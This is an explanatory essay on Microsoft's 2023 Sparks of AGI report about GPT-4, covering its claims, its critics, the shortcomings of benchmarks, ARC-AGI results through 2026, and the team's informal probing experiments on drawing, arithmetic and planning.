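# The Sparks of AGI report and open-ended testing of language models

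## What was the Sparks of AGI report, and what did it claim?

The Sparks of AGI report is a 155-page paper about GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. It was posted online the same month. Fourteen researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, wrote it after months of private access to an early version of the model. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) argued that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. It also argued that the usual tests could no longer measure such a system, and that researchers should explore it with tasks they devise themselves.

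### Language models and the tests for them

A language model is a program that computes which word is likely to come next in a text. Phones do a small version of this. In an example from This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 radio account of the Microsoft work, someone types "Sorry, I'm gonna be home" and the keyboard offers "late". To train a large model, engineers feed it a vast amount of text with the next word missing, compare its guess with the real word, and adjust the numbers inside the program so that later guesses improve. To write an answer, the trained model produces one word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The user's starting text, called the prompt, can be a bare question or a page of instructions with worked examples, and its wording can change the quality of the answer a good deal.

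Nobody writes rules for law or arithmetic into a language model. It acquires any skill it has by learning to predict text. This makes every good answer ambiguous, because the model may have worked it out, or its training text may have contained something very similar.

Researchers have mostly measured progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, so that anyone can test two systems and compare their scores. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. The comparison is unreliable if a model's training data contains the test items or near copies of them, a problem called contamination. A benchmark can also become saturated, which means the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Both MMLU and HumanEval are saturated.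 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites scores of 93% on MMLU and 99% on HumanEval for OpenAI models released before GPT-5.

GPT-4 is now an old model. It led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, for about a year. Its score on that index is 126, compared with about 162 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The leading models of late 2026 are even stronger.

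### How the report came about

The Microsoft researchers say they were sceptical of GPT-4 at first. In September 2022, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research and one of the report's fourteen authors, watched a demonstration in which the model answered a biology exam question and then explained why the answer was right. Lee told This American Life that he took it for "a correlation machine" with no grasp of cause and effect. In *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a Microsoft Research podcast series he began in 2025, he recalled being annoyed at colleagues who seemed impressed, because he thought the technology had duped them. He changed his mind only after using it himself.

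Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author and a machine learning theorist, had spent a year trying to prove that models of this type could never reason. In a Microsoft Research podcast in June 2025, when he worked at OpenAI, he told Lee about a meeting the two of them had with Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. Bubeck brought an example of something he thought no language model would ever manage. Gates had recently seen OpenAI's new model at a dinner at his house, and suggested that they try the example on it. The model solved it on the spot.

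Lee chose a few researchers to study the model, starting with Bubeck. They had an earlier version than the one the public later used. It was still in development and handled only text, and OpenAI had not yet tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation. According to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), the team had this version for six months and made its observations while working to connect GPT-4 to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft confirmed in mid-March 2023 that the new Bing had run on an early GPT-4 for the previous five weeks, so some of the public had used the model before its release without knowing it.

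Everyone with access had to sign a secrecy agreement. A small group of them met every Friday in a conference room to share what they had seen, because they could not discuss it with anyone outside. All fourteen authors came to similar views. One of them, the mathematician Ronen Eldan, had expected a machine that bluffs its way through a conversation, but he told This American Life that he eventually ran out of arguments for that position.

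The researchers' change of mind should surely carry some weight, because they knew the technology well and had expected it to fail. But secrecy cut them off from the critics who would have pressed hardest, leaving only colleagues with striking results of their own to challenge what they found. They did challenge each other. One author, for example, first thought the model must have memorised a drawing it had produced. But this was a much weaker check than giving the model to a rival laboratory would have been.

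### What it claimed

The report's claims differ a lot in strength, and only one of them is about AGI.

Sparks of AGI first claims that GPT-4 could solve novel and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology and other fields "without needing any special prompting", according to the abstract as quoted by BigDATAwire. The model was text-only, so "vision" here covers such things as writing code that draws a picture when someone runs it. Earlier systems usually needed extra training for the particular job or a prompt full of worked examples. A model that needs neither in many fields is more general in the ordinary sense of the word.

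The claim is weakest in calling the tasks "novel", because OpenAI kept the make-up of GPT-4's training data secret, as The Decoder pointed out. The researchers had to judge for themselves whether a task was likely to exist online already. The claim about prompting also needs qualifying, because the prompt still mattered, at least for arithmetic. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast released the same month as the report, Bubeck said that GPT-4 did sums somewhat more accurately if the user asked it to print each step.

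The abstract's second claim is that GPT-4's performance on all of these tasks was "strikingly close to human-level performance", and often far above that of earlier models such as ChatGPT. In the same podcast, Bubeck gave an example of why this comparison depends on the test. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the website that hosted it. He nevertheless called it "a little bit misleading" to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4 as an engineer. Interviews designed for people don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because people do, but GPT-4 did not. Bubeck also said that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and then make a mistake adding two numbers. When abilities are this uneven, an average score is a poor guide to how GPT-4 compares with any actual person.

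The report became famous for claiming that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* quotes the researchers as calling GPT-4 "a significant step towards AGI", while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the report's first critics, picked out a sentence saying that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence". These claims differ, since an early version of AGI is already a kind of AGI, whereas a step towards AGI can still be very far from it. The Decoder settled on the mildest reading, that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than older models, which few people would have disputed.

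"Sparks of AGI" defines AGI, according to Axios, as systems with broad capabilities of intelligence, including reasoning, planning and the ability to learn from experience, all "at or above human-level". The list of abilities comes from a 1994 definition of intelligence. GPT-4 fell short of this standard, as Bubeck acknowledged. He told Microsoft Research that it could not plan ahead because it produced its answer one word at a time and had no way to work out a whole plan first. It also could not retain what it learned, so a user who explained a new software tool to it one day would have to explain it again the next.

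That is two of the three abilities the definition names. The word "incomplete" has to cover the lack of both, and the sentence doesn't specify how much a system can lack and still count as an incomplete AGI. Marcus made this point by asking whether a calculator might qualify.

Bubeck accepted his interviewer's distinction between "lowercase" and "uppercase" AGI. He considered GPT-4 lowercase AGI because it could take up more or less any topic, reason about it, use tools and hold a conversation. He thought it would become uppercase AGI if memory and learning were added. He did not think a general intelligence needed a body, and he considered whether it needed its own motives a more philosophical than technical question. Nor did he think it had to cope with every possible environment or act optimally, since people do neither. His position is coherent, but more modest than most readers would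 infer from the report's title.

### What the authors conceded

The report contains a fair number of disclaimers. The Decoder quotes the central one, which is that progress towards AGI does not mean that GPT-4 is perfect at what it does, comes close to doing anything a human can do, or has inner motivation and goals. The report acknowledges that each of the last two features appears in some definitions of AGI, so in effect it does not claim that GPT-4 meets those definitions. It describes the model's patterns of intelligence as "decidedly not human-like" and reports that the model still made mathematical mistakes and still hallucinated, meaning that it stated false things as if they were facts.

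The introduction also concedes that the approach is "subjective and informal" and may not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed to this in a New York Times story reprinted by the Khaleej Times, and called the report an example of companies turning the research paper into a public relations pitch. The authors deserve some credit for the admission, but it fits poorly with their stated aim. They used the examples to support a conclusion they had already reached, sharing their exploration "in support of our assessment that a technological leap has been achieved", as quoted by BigDATAwire.

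Outsiders could not check the examples either. The version that the team tested was never public, and Microsoft said that the public one was less powerful, according to the same New York Times story. If someone tried one of the report's tasks on the public GPT-4 and got a worse answer, that did not necessarily show that the report was wrong about the version it described.

Bubeck and Lee told the newspaper that they had not known what to call the behaviour they were seeing, and that they chose the title "Sparks of AGI" hoping to energise their fellow researchers. The phrase does not name a measured quantity or a threshold that GPT-4 had crossed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that March that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI", though he found it remarkable that people were having the debate at all.

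### The claim about method

The Sparks of AGI report also argues for a way to study systems like GPT-4. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that he tested intelligence by asking creative and difficult questions whose answers could not be found online, then having the model explain itself, inspect its own answers, and respond to a change. We call this open-ended probing, meaning testing in which the examiner invents the tasks and follows up on the answers, with no fixed task list or score. The team also ran GPT-4 through many exams and benchmarks. Bubeck did not object to these as such, but complained that he could no longer learn much about this model from their scores.

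One can accept this reasoning and still reject the claim about AGI. If a benchmark has leaked into the training data, its scores are unreliable however capable the model is, and inventing new tasks is a sensible response. An examiner who probes a model with an open mind may well be less impressed than the benchmark scores would suggest. Conversely, someone might think GPT-4 deserved the AGI label for its results in law and medical licensing exams, but see no value in asking it to draw unicorns or solve riddles.

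The two claims are not fully independent, however, because the report relies on open-ended probing for much of its case about AGI. If the probing was unsound, that case loses most of its support, although GPT-4 might still have had the abilities in question. The secrecy about the training data, which Marcus considered the deeper problem, weakens both claims because it makes benchmark scores hard to trust and prevents anyone outside OpenAI from confirming that a freshly invented task was new to the model.

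## Why did the authors think benchmarks were no longer enough?

Bubeck told Microsoft Research in March 2023 that machine learning had advanced for decades by beating benchmarks a percentage point at a time. That suited programs with one narrow job, such as telling cats from dogs. He thought the approach did not work for GPT-4, for four reasons. GPT-4 might have seen the test questions during training. The tests were too easy for it. Exams written for people rest on assumptions that don't hold for GPT-4. And much of what he wanted to test, such as creativity and conversation, has no single right answer for a program to check.

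Each of these four problems is a good objection to only some benchmarks, and researchers have since built tests that avoid one or another of the problems. A different argument, which appeared three years later, comes closest to being an objection to benchmarks in general.

### Leaked questions

Bubeck's evidence for a leak came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that Google had released. Its makers put a unique, meaningless string of characters in the files. Nobody would type the string by chance, so a model that can reproduce it must have been trained on text that contained it. GPT-4 could reproduce it, so Bubeck concluded that the model "has seen all of Big Bench" and that testing it on the collection was pointless.

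This goes a bit further than the evidence does. The same string appears in many files, so a model could learn it from a fraction of them, or from a web page that quotes it. A string that occurs hundreds of times is also much easier to memorise than the answer to a question that occurs once. We can't tell from the string how many BIG-bench questions were in GPT-4's training data, or how many it would have answered from memory. Bubeck didn't need to know that, though, because anyone who offers a BIG-bench score as evidence of reasoning has to rule out memory, and nobody outside OpenAI could do so while the training data stayed secret.

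The obvious reply is to keep the questions secret too. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, does this. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the series to test whether a system can solve unfamiliar kinds of visual puzzles. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the developer's servers, so it calls the set it uses for this "semi-private". In its yearly competition, contestants submit a program that can run offline, and the puzzles that decide the result stay hidden.

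Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with a score of 91.25% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Leaked answers are very unlikely to explain this increase.

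However, entrants can still know what kind of questions to expect when the questions themselves are secret. The 2025 winners used a lot of synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples for the program to practise on. This isn't dishonest, but it means a high score on secret puzzles can come from long practice on very similar ones.

Examiners can also write new questions for each round of testing. This is close to what Bubeck's team did, except that in a benchmark every model gets the same new questions and the same marking. The drawback is that published questions may end up in the next model's training data, so the fair comparisons are between models that take the test at about the same time.

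A third reply is to make the test interactive, so that what the model sees next depends on what it just did. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves at each step. The player has to act to discover the rules, the goal, and which cells make up an object. ARC Prize (2026) also keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

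### Tests that were too easy

Bubeck said of benchmarks that GPT-4 "crushes all of them, hands down", including the medical licensing exam and the multistate bar exam. That may have been true of the tests he had in mind, but people could still have written a fixed test that GPT-4 would have failed. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model that came out two years later.

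The length of time a hard test stays hard has changed since then. Most of the figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, but the December 2025 figure is from ARC Prize (2025) and the score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 is from Zeng and colleagues. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 in two ways, once with the same standard setup for every company's model and once with features that the model's developer designed for it. The standard scores for the November models are from Faisal (2026), who reported them in *ARC Prize 2026* after the foundation released its yearly results on December 4.

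| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
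| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in eighteen months. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the standard setup rose from under 1% to 81.2% in less than nine months. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4 and, according to Faisal, hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027.

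Bubeck's complaint has become more accurate with time. In 2023, researchers responded to an easy benchmark by writing a harder one. That still works, but the harder benchmarks don't last as long as they used to. If a test takes a year to build and lasts nine months, its makers have to start on the replacement before they know what they will learn from the current one.

A benchmark can stay useful after models get every answer right if it also measures something else. ARC-AGI-3 is scored on the number of moves a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more moves than the baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* admits that the foundation had expected models to solve the games but need far more trial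 and error than people. With OpenAI's own features switched on, GPT-6 Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels. The prediction was wrong, but the measure was sensible, and without it no one could have discovered the error.

### Exams written for people

Bubeck's third complaint came from the mock job interviews for Amazon, Google and Meta, which GPT-4 passed despite having no memory from one day to the next. The scores may well have been accurate, since GPT-4 could solve the kind of programming problem that comes up in these interviews, but they didn't show that it could do the job. An employer can draw that conclusion about a person, because people who solve such problems nearly always have the ordinary abilities that the job also needs, and nobody bothers to test for those. GPT-4 could solve the problems but lacked one of those abilities, memory from day to day. This is a problem of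 construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It is worst when researchers give machines a test designed for people and draw the same conclusions from the results. Someone designing a test for machines can include a check for memory.

It is easy to let a human assumption back into a test, even one built for machines. Under ARC Prize's standard setup, a model playing ARC-AGI-3 can carry forward only the notes it writes down, while human players remember their earlier thinking without notes. With OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. The standard setup had made the model look much worse at games than it was. A hidden assumption about memory had caused the opposite error three years earlier, in 2023, when it made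 GPT-4 look more employable than it was.

The comparison with people can also favor the model. In a third setup, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code, and the model built a small set of tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted guards' movements. The human players had no tools, not even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

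### Work with no answer key

Bubeck used film reviews to show how scoring breaks down for creative work. Suppose a benchmark contains descriptions of films, each with a positive review written by a person, and the model writes its own review from each description. A program that rewards similarity to the human review will mark down a different one, even if it is better. He said this was a practical problem for his team, because GPT-4 often did a better job than the people who had written the reference answers.

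That is a strong objection to scoring by answer key. It has much less force if human judges compare the models' answers with each other, since then nobody has to decide in advance what a good answer looks like. One current example is AA-3D, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which models build interactive 3D scenes and people rate the results. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes 55 such tasks. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a single number. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a comparison with probability

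$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271 points on November 10 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204, so judges should prefer Fable's scene about 60% of the time. Their 95% confidence intervals, 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable and 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet, don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. A week later GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead with 1,318, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

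Evaluators can therefore score creative work and estimate how uncertain the scores are. But the scores measure preference, and a judge may favour an attractive scene over one that works properly. A rating of 1,271 is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, so it doesn't show whether any of the scenes was good enough to sell.

Bubeck also considered interaction to be the essence of intelligence, and using human judges doesn't fully address that point. He said that a search engine can answer plenty of hard questions and nobody thinks it is intelligent, whereas GPT-4 could explain its answers and discuss them. But an examiner who follows up on answers will ask each model different things, so the models won't have taken the same test. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by letting the model interact with a game whose rules are fixed. That tests exploring and planning, but not conversation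 with a person, who has no fixed rules. I think open-ended probing is still justified for testing conversation.

### Scores that are too high, and scores that are too low

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case against relying on benchmarks. They argue that scores can overstate or understate a model's capabilities, and that writing better questions won't entirely fix this.

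Benchmark scores can be too high because developers can train models on similar tasks. A benchmark needs precisely specified tasks and a program that checks the results, and so does reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task many times and adjusts towards the attempts that score well. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for running tests, also serves as a platform for this sort of training. Keeping the test questions hidden offers limited protection, since developers can train a model on public questions that look very similar.

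This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen the questions themselves. It has become very good at that type of question. If practice has taught a model to program, its high programming score isn't inflated. The score becomes misleading when the part of the job that a program can check improves faster than the rest. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, marks a repair as correct if it passes the project's tests. Kapoor and colleagues report that the projects' maintainers would reject many of the repairs that pass. That is decent evidence of a gap in programming between the work a program can check and the rest of the job. It is hard to know how wide the gap is in other fields, because it consists of the things nobody has managed to score.

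The ARC-AGI results don't settle it either. Scores rose from under 1% to 81% in nine months, which we would expect either if developers had trained hard on unfamiliar games or if the models had become better at reasoning in general.

Scores can also be too low, because a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can't spend much on any one of them. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run, which Anthropic's Claude built from scratch for about $20,000. Repeating that several hundred times to get an average would be too expensive. A model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. If a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, it may get stuck on a task it could otherwise do. A person could solve the puzzle for it, but not across hundreds of tasks every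 time someone runs the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 is a very clear case of a benchmark whose scores were too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once the software kept its reasoning and condensed its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with the two settings. NVIDIA (2026) then built a fuller system around Claude Opus 5 and raised its score from 30% to 100%.

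GPT-6 Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the setup and on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the best run with the standard setup cost about $26,000 and scored 62.7%. Kapoor and colleagues emphasize money, and they are surely right to for jobs like the compiler, but here the way the software handled the model's memory mattered more.

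The highest score is not necessarily the true one. Zeng and colleagues got 99% on the public games with a system in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran any game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the better result. This is a reasonable way to find out what the models can do at their best, but it would be a bad way to decide which of two models is better.

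### What benchmarks still do better

Benchmarks have their clearest advantage in comparing AI systems, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. The open-world evaluations they recommend alongside benchmarks give a system one long job and run it once or twice, so luck may affect the result more than the choice of model does. A benchmark averages over many tasks, and anyone can run it again. It also lets researchers who have never met work on the same problem and see whose method works best. Kapoor and colleagues quote the statistician David Donoho, who called this way of working the "secret sauce" of machine learning's success.

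Artificial Analysis, for example, claims that GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. This is very useful to anyone paying for the models. Establishing it through informal probing would take an enormous amount of work, and two examiners might still disagree.

But a comparison needs fixed conditions as well as fixed questions. With the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 81.2% to 70.3%. With each developer's own features, GPT-6.2 Astra leads 100% to 97.7%. ARC Prize publishes both figures because it thinks the first measures how models do under identical conditions and the second measures how well each does with the features its maker provides.

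The Decoder quotes a rule that Chollet has proposed for the second kind of test. Developers may use general settings available to all their customers, but not software made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but thinks it is tolerable if they report the settings and the cost. That seems right to me, because identical conditions may handicap one model more than another and so are not obviously fairer.

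Two of the main claims in the Sparks of AGI report were that GPT-4 came close to human performance and that it went far beyond earlier models. Bubeck had good reasons to distrust the benchmarks of 2023, but giving up on them also meant giving up the best tool for supporting these comparisons. Inventing new questions was a good way to find out what GPT-4 could do, but to show how much better it was than ChatGPT, the team would have had to ask both models the same new questions and mark the answers by the same rule.

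## What did the researchers try, and what did they find?

Bubeck's team began with mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, and GPT-4 impressed them on both. But Bubeck told Microsoft Research that they kept wondering whether the answers came from the internet, and they spent much of their later work trying to rule this out.

Typically, a researcher made up a task and read GPT-4's answer. If the answer was good, they might change the task slightly or ask for an explanation, because a model that had memorised the answer should do badly at both. For some tasks, they also gave ChatGPT the same task to see how much GPT-4 had improved on it. They looked for failures too, and tried to work out what the failed tasks had in common.

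### The unicorn

Bubeck wondered whether a model that had only ever processed text could draw. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that scientists use to put diagrams in their papers. A TikZ program is a list of instructions, such as "draw an oval of this size at these coordinates", which a separate program turns into a picture. GPT-4 returned code for an oval body on four rectangular legs, with small squares for hooves, a mane, and a yellow triangular horn on top of an oval head. The unicorn was crude but recognisable. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had grasped the concept, since it had put the right parts in the right places.

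Ece Kamar, one of Bubeck's co-authors, suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn. Bubeck was confident that it hadn't, because nobody would draw one in TikZ, a language meant for mathematics. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4 could have learned from a lot of other drawing code even if none of it depicted a unicorn. Belouadi and Lauscher (2023) collected 120,000 captioned TikZ drawings for *AutomaTikZ*. However, they also tested GPT-4 on scientific figures and found that it was not prone to copying memorised ones. Its figures tended to be simpler than those people draw, which is consistent with its simple unicorn.

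The follow-up is better evidence than the drawing. According to This American Life, the researchers deleted the lines of code that drew the horn and turned the unicorn to face the other way. They pasted the result into a new session, which had no record of the first, and asked GPT-4 to add the missing horn. GPT-4 put it on the head. A memorised unicorn would have been little help, because the head had moved. GPT-4 had to work out from a list of shapes and coordinates which shape was the head and where its top was. This shows that it could connect code to the layout of a picture, at least for a simple picture and a simple change. Later researchers studied whether models can cope with drawings rotated in other ways.

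### Primes, eggs and a cat

One of the team's first requests was for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The standard proof, which is over two thousand years old, starts by multiplying together all the primes on any finite list and adding 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are not on the list, and no finite list can be complete. GPT-4 produced a proof that rhymed, and Bubeck later told an audience at MIT that it made him wonder what was going on, the Khaleej Times reported.

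The proof appears in many textbooks, so GPT-4 didn't have to come up with any new mathematics. The hard part was finding rhymes that kept the argument intact. The task is therefore a weak test of mathematics, though a decent one of writing and of combining two things that rarely occur together.

The stacking problem drew less on well-known material. Bubeck asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on top of the bottle and the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 suggested putting the book at the bottom, arranging the eggs on it in a 3-by-3 square, and laying the laptop across the eggs. The bottle would go on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap with its point facing up. Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer" and inferred that GPT-4 had some understanding of the objects' shapes and how they would bear weight.

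GPT-4's answer is clearly much better than ChatGPT's. It is less clear that the answer is right, since eggs roll and nothing on a flat book holds them in place. Bubeck judged the answer by reading it, and a reader will naturally be impressed by the idea of spreading nine eggs into a square. Trying the arrangement with real eggs would have been a stricter test.

Lee tried a type of story that psychologists use to test theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In the story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. Lee asked what everyone thinks when they both return. GPT-4 answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket and Mark thinks it is in the box. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box, and that the box and the basket think nothing because they are not sentient.

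Bubeck and Lee drew different conclusions from such answers. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that he could not really distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's, and said he had learned something from its advice about an argument with his wife. Lee was still unwilling to say that the model truly understood. The comparison with ChatGPT is less clear here than for the eggs. This American Life reported that ChatGPT could make no sense of these questions, but Bubeck mentioned a paper that put ChatGPT at roughly the level of a seven-year-old. Most children can follow a story like the one about the cat well before that age. The story is also well known, so GPT-4 had probably read others like it. Researchers later altered such stories to see whether models still got them right.

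Other requests had no right answer. The team asked for a letter in which Mahatma Gandhi tells his wife why an electron should be president of the United States, and for a Socratic dialogue on the dangers of language models. They also asked for a program that estimates someone's risk of diabetes from data such as their age, weight and blood tests. GPT-4 managed all of these, and its responses suggested to the team a "deep and flexible understanding". Kamar acknowledged, though, that its behaviour was not always consistent.

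### Tools that worked backwards

The team also tested whether GPT-4 could make up for its weaknesses by using other programs. They listed commands in the prompt, including ones to search the web, do a calculation and pick out a character from a piece of text. GPT-4 wrote the appropriate command when it needed one. Bubeck said that a user could even invent an API (a set of commands that a program offers to other programs) and describe it in plain English, and GPT-4 would use it to solve a problem.

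One could object that a prompt full of commands encourages the model to write them. A more serious problem came up when the authors gave GPT-4 an easy task and an API whose functions worked in reverse, including one that picked out a character and another that joined pieces of text. GPT-4 used both as if they worked normally. In one exchange it even flagged a function's reversal as an error.

This failure makes the successes harder to interpret. If an invented command behaves much like a familiar one, a model can use it correctly either by following the description or by ignoring it and following the familiar pattern. The two approaches give different results only when the command does something odd, and in this case GPT-4 followed the familiar pattern.

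### Arithmetic

GPT-4 made basic mistakes. It played tic-tac-toe badly, and it placed the McDonald's at Seattle's airport at gate C2 instead of B3. Bubeck said that if GPT-4 made something up while summarising a text, a second session of GPT-4 would detect it immediately. That check worked because the second session could compare the summary with the text, but it had no source to compare with a claim about an airport.

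The authors learned more from its errors in arithmetic. One of their examples was

$$116 \times 114 + 178 \times 157 = 13{,}224 + 27{,}946 = 41{,}170$$

A model that answers immediately has to write 41,170 from left to right, starting with 4 and 1. The thousands in the two products, 13,224 and 27,946, add up to only 40. The extra 1 is carried from the last three digits, because 224 + 946 = 1,170. So the model has to compute both products and add their last three digits before it can get the second digit right.

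Multiplication has the same difficulty. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) sets out the dependence exactly. Count the digits of each number from the right, starting at zero, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Then digit $c_k$ of the product is

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where $r_k$ is the carry into the next column and $r_{-1}=0$. For 116 × 114 the column sums $s_k$ are 24, 10, 11, 2 and 1, and carrying turns them into 13,224. Each carry depends on the one before it, so every digit depends on all the columns to its right. The digit a model has to write first depends on everything.

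The team then prompted GPT-4 to think step by step, write down all the intermediate steps, and only then give the solution. Its accuracy on expressions like this one rose to 100% when the numbers were between 1 and 40, and to 90% when they were between 1 and 200. Once GPT-4 had written down 13,224 and 27,946, it could use them like any other text in its context, so it made several easier predictions instead of one very hard one.

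GPT-4 could evidently do enough arithmetic to solve most of these problems, but had no room for intermediate steps if it had to answer at once. Writing out the steps only partly solved this. Bubeck noticed that GPT-4 often skipped one, and later that year *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) still found the public version unreliable at addition and multiplication.

### The planning diagnosis

Bubeck's favourite demonstration of GPT-4's limits was an arithmetic puzzle, which Newport recounts from Bubeck's MIT talk in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*. The team gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change a single number on the left so that the total became 106. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. The total has to rise by 14. Adding 1 to the 7 raises it by 4, adding 1 to either 8 raises it by 8, and adding 1 to the 4 raises it by 7, so the answer is to change the 4 to a 6. A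 person can work this out by testing the options before replying.

In his interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck described a similar puzzle in which the model could change one digit. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and wrote that changing it would work. When it didn't, the mistake became part of the text from which GPT-4 predicted its next words, or as Bubeck put it, "part of its truth". The model then made further mistakes that justified the first.

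The team found a similar failure in poetry. They asked GPT-4 for a poem that made sense and whose last line was its first line in reverse. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so it had to end with the ungrammatical "Crowd the across voice his heard I." Avoiding this would have required planning the last line while writing the first.

The authors saw these failures as signs of the inability to plan that Bubeck blamed on word-by-word output. Outsiders came to similar views. The blog post *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* describes a problem that its author designed to require forethought. Asked for a three-digit prime, GPT-4 chose the digits 2, 3 and 7, joined them into 237, and explained that only 1 and 237 divide it. But 237 is 3 × 79. The three digits add up to 12, so every number that uses each of them once is divisible by 3, and GPT-4 had ruled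 out a prime when it chose them.

The diagnosis is plausible, but these examples don't establish it as firmly as the authors suggested. Bubeck told the MIT audience that GPT-4's arithmetic was "shaky". The equation puzzle requires both arithmetic and a search through the options, so a wrong answer could come from a mistake in either. One reader of the report explained the poem differently, suggesting that GPT-4 had copied the pattern of a sample line, "I saw her smile in the morning light", which is also nonsense in reverse.

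The same reader proposed a narrower diagnosis, that GPT-4 could not plan without writing the plan down. This fits the arithmetic results better, because written steps helped so much there. It is still a serious limitation, because if a user has to lay out the steps, the user is doing the planning.

### Models that reason before they answer

If producing one word at a time prevents planning, only a new design will help later models. But if the trouble is that the model answers too soon, training later models to write out their working first might be enough.

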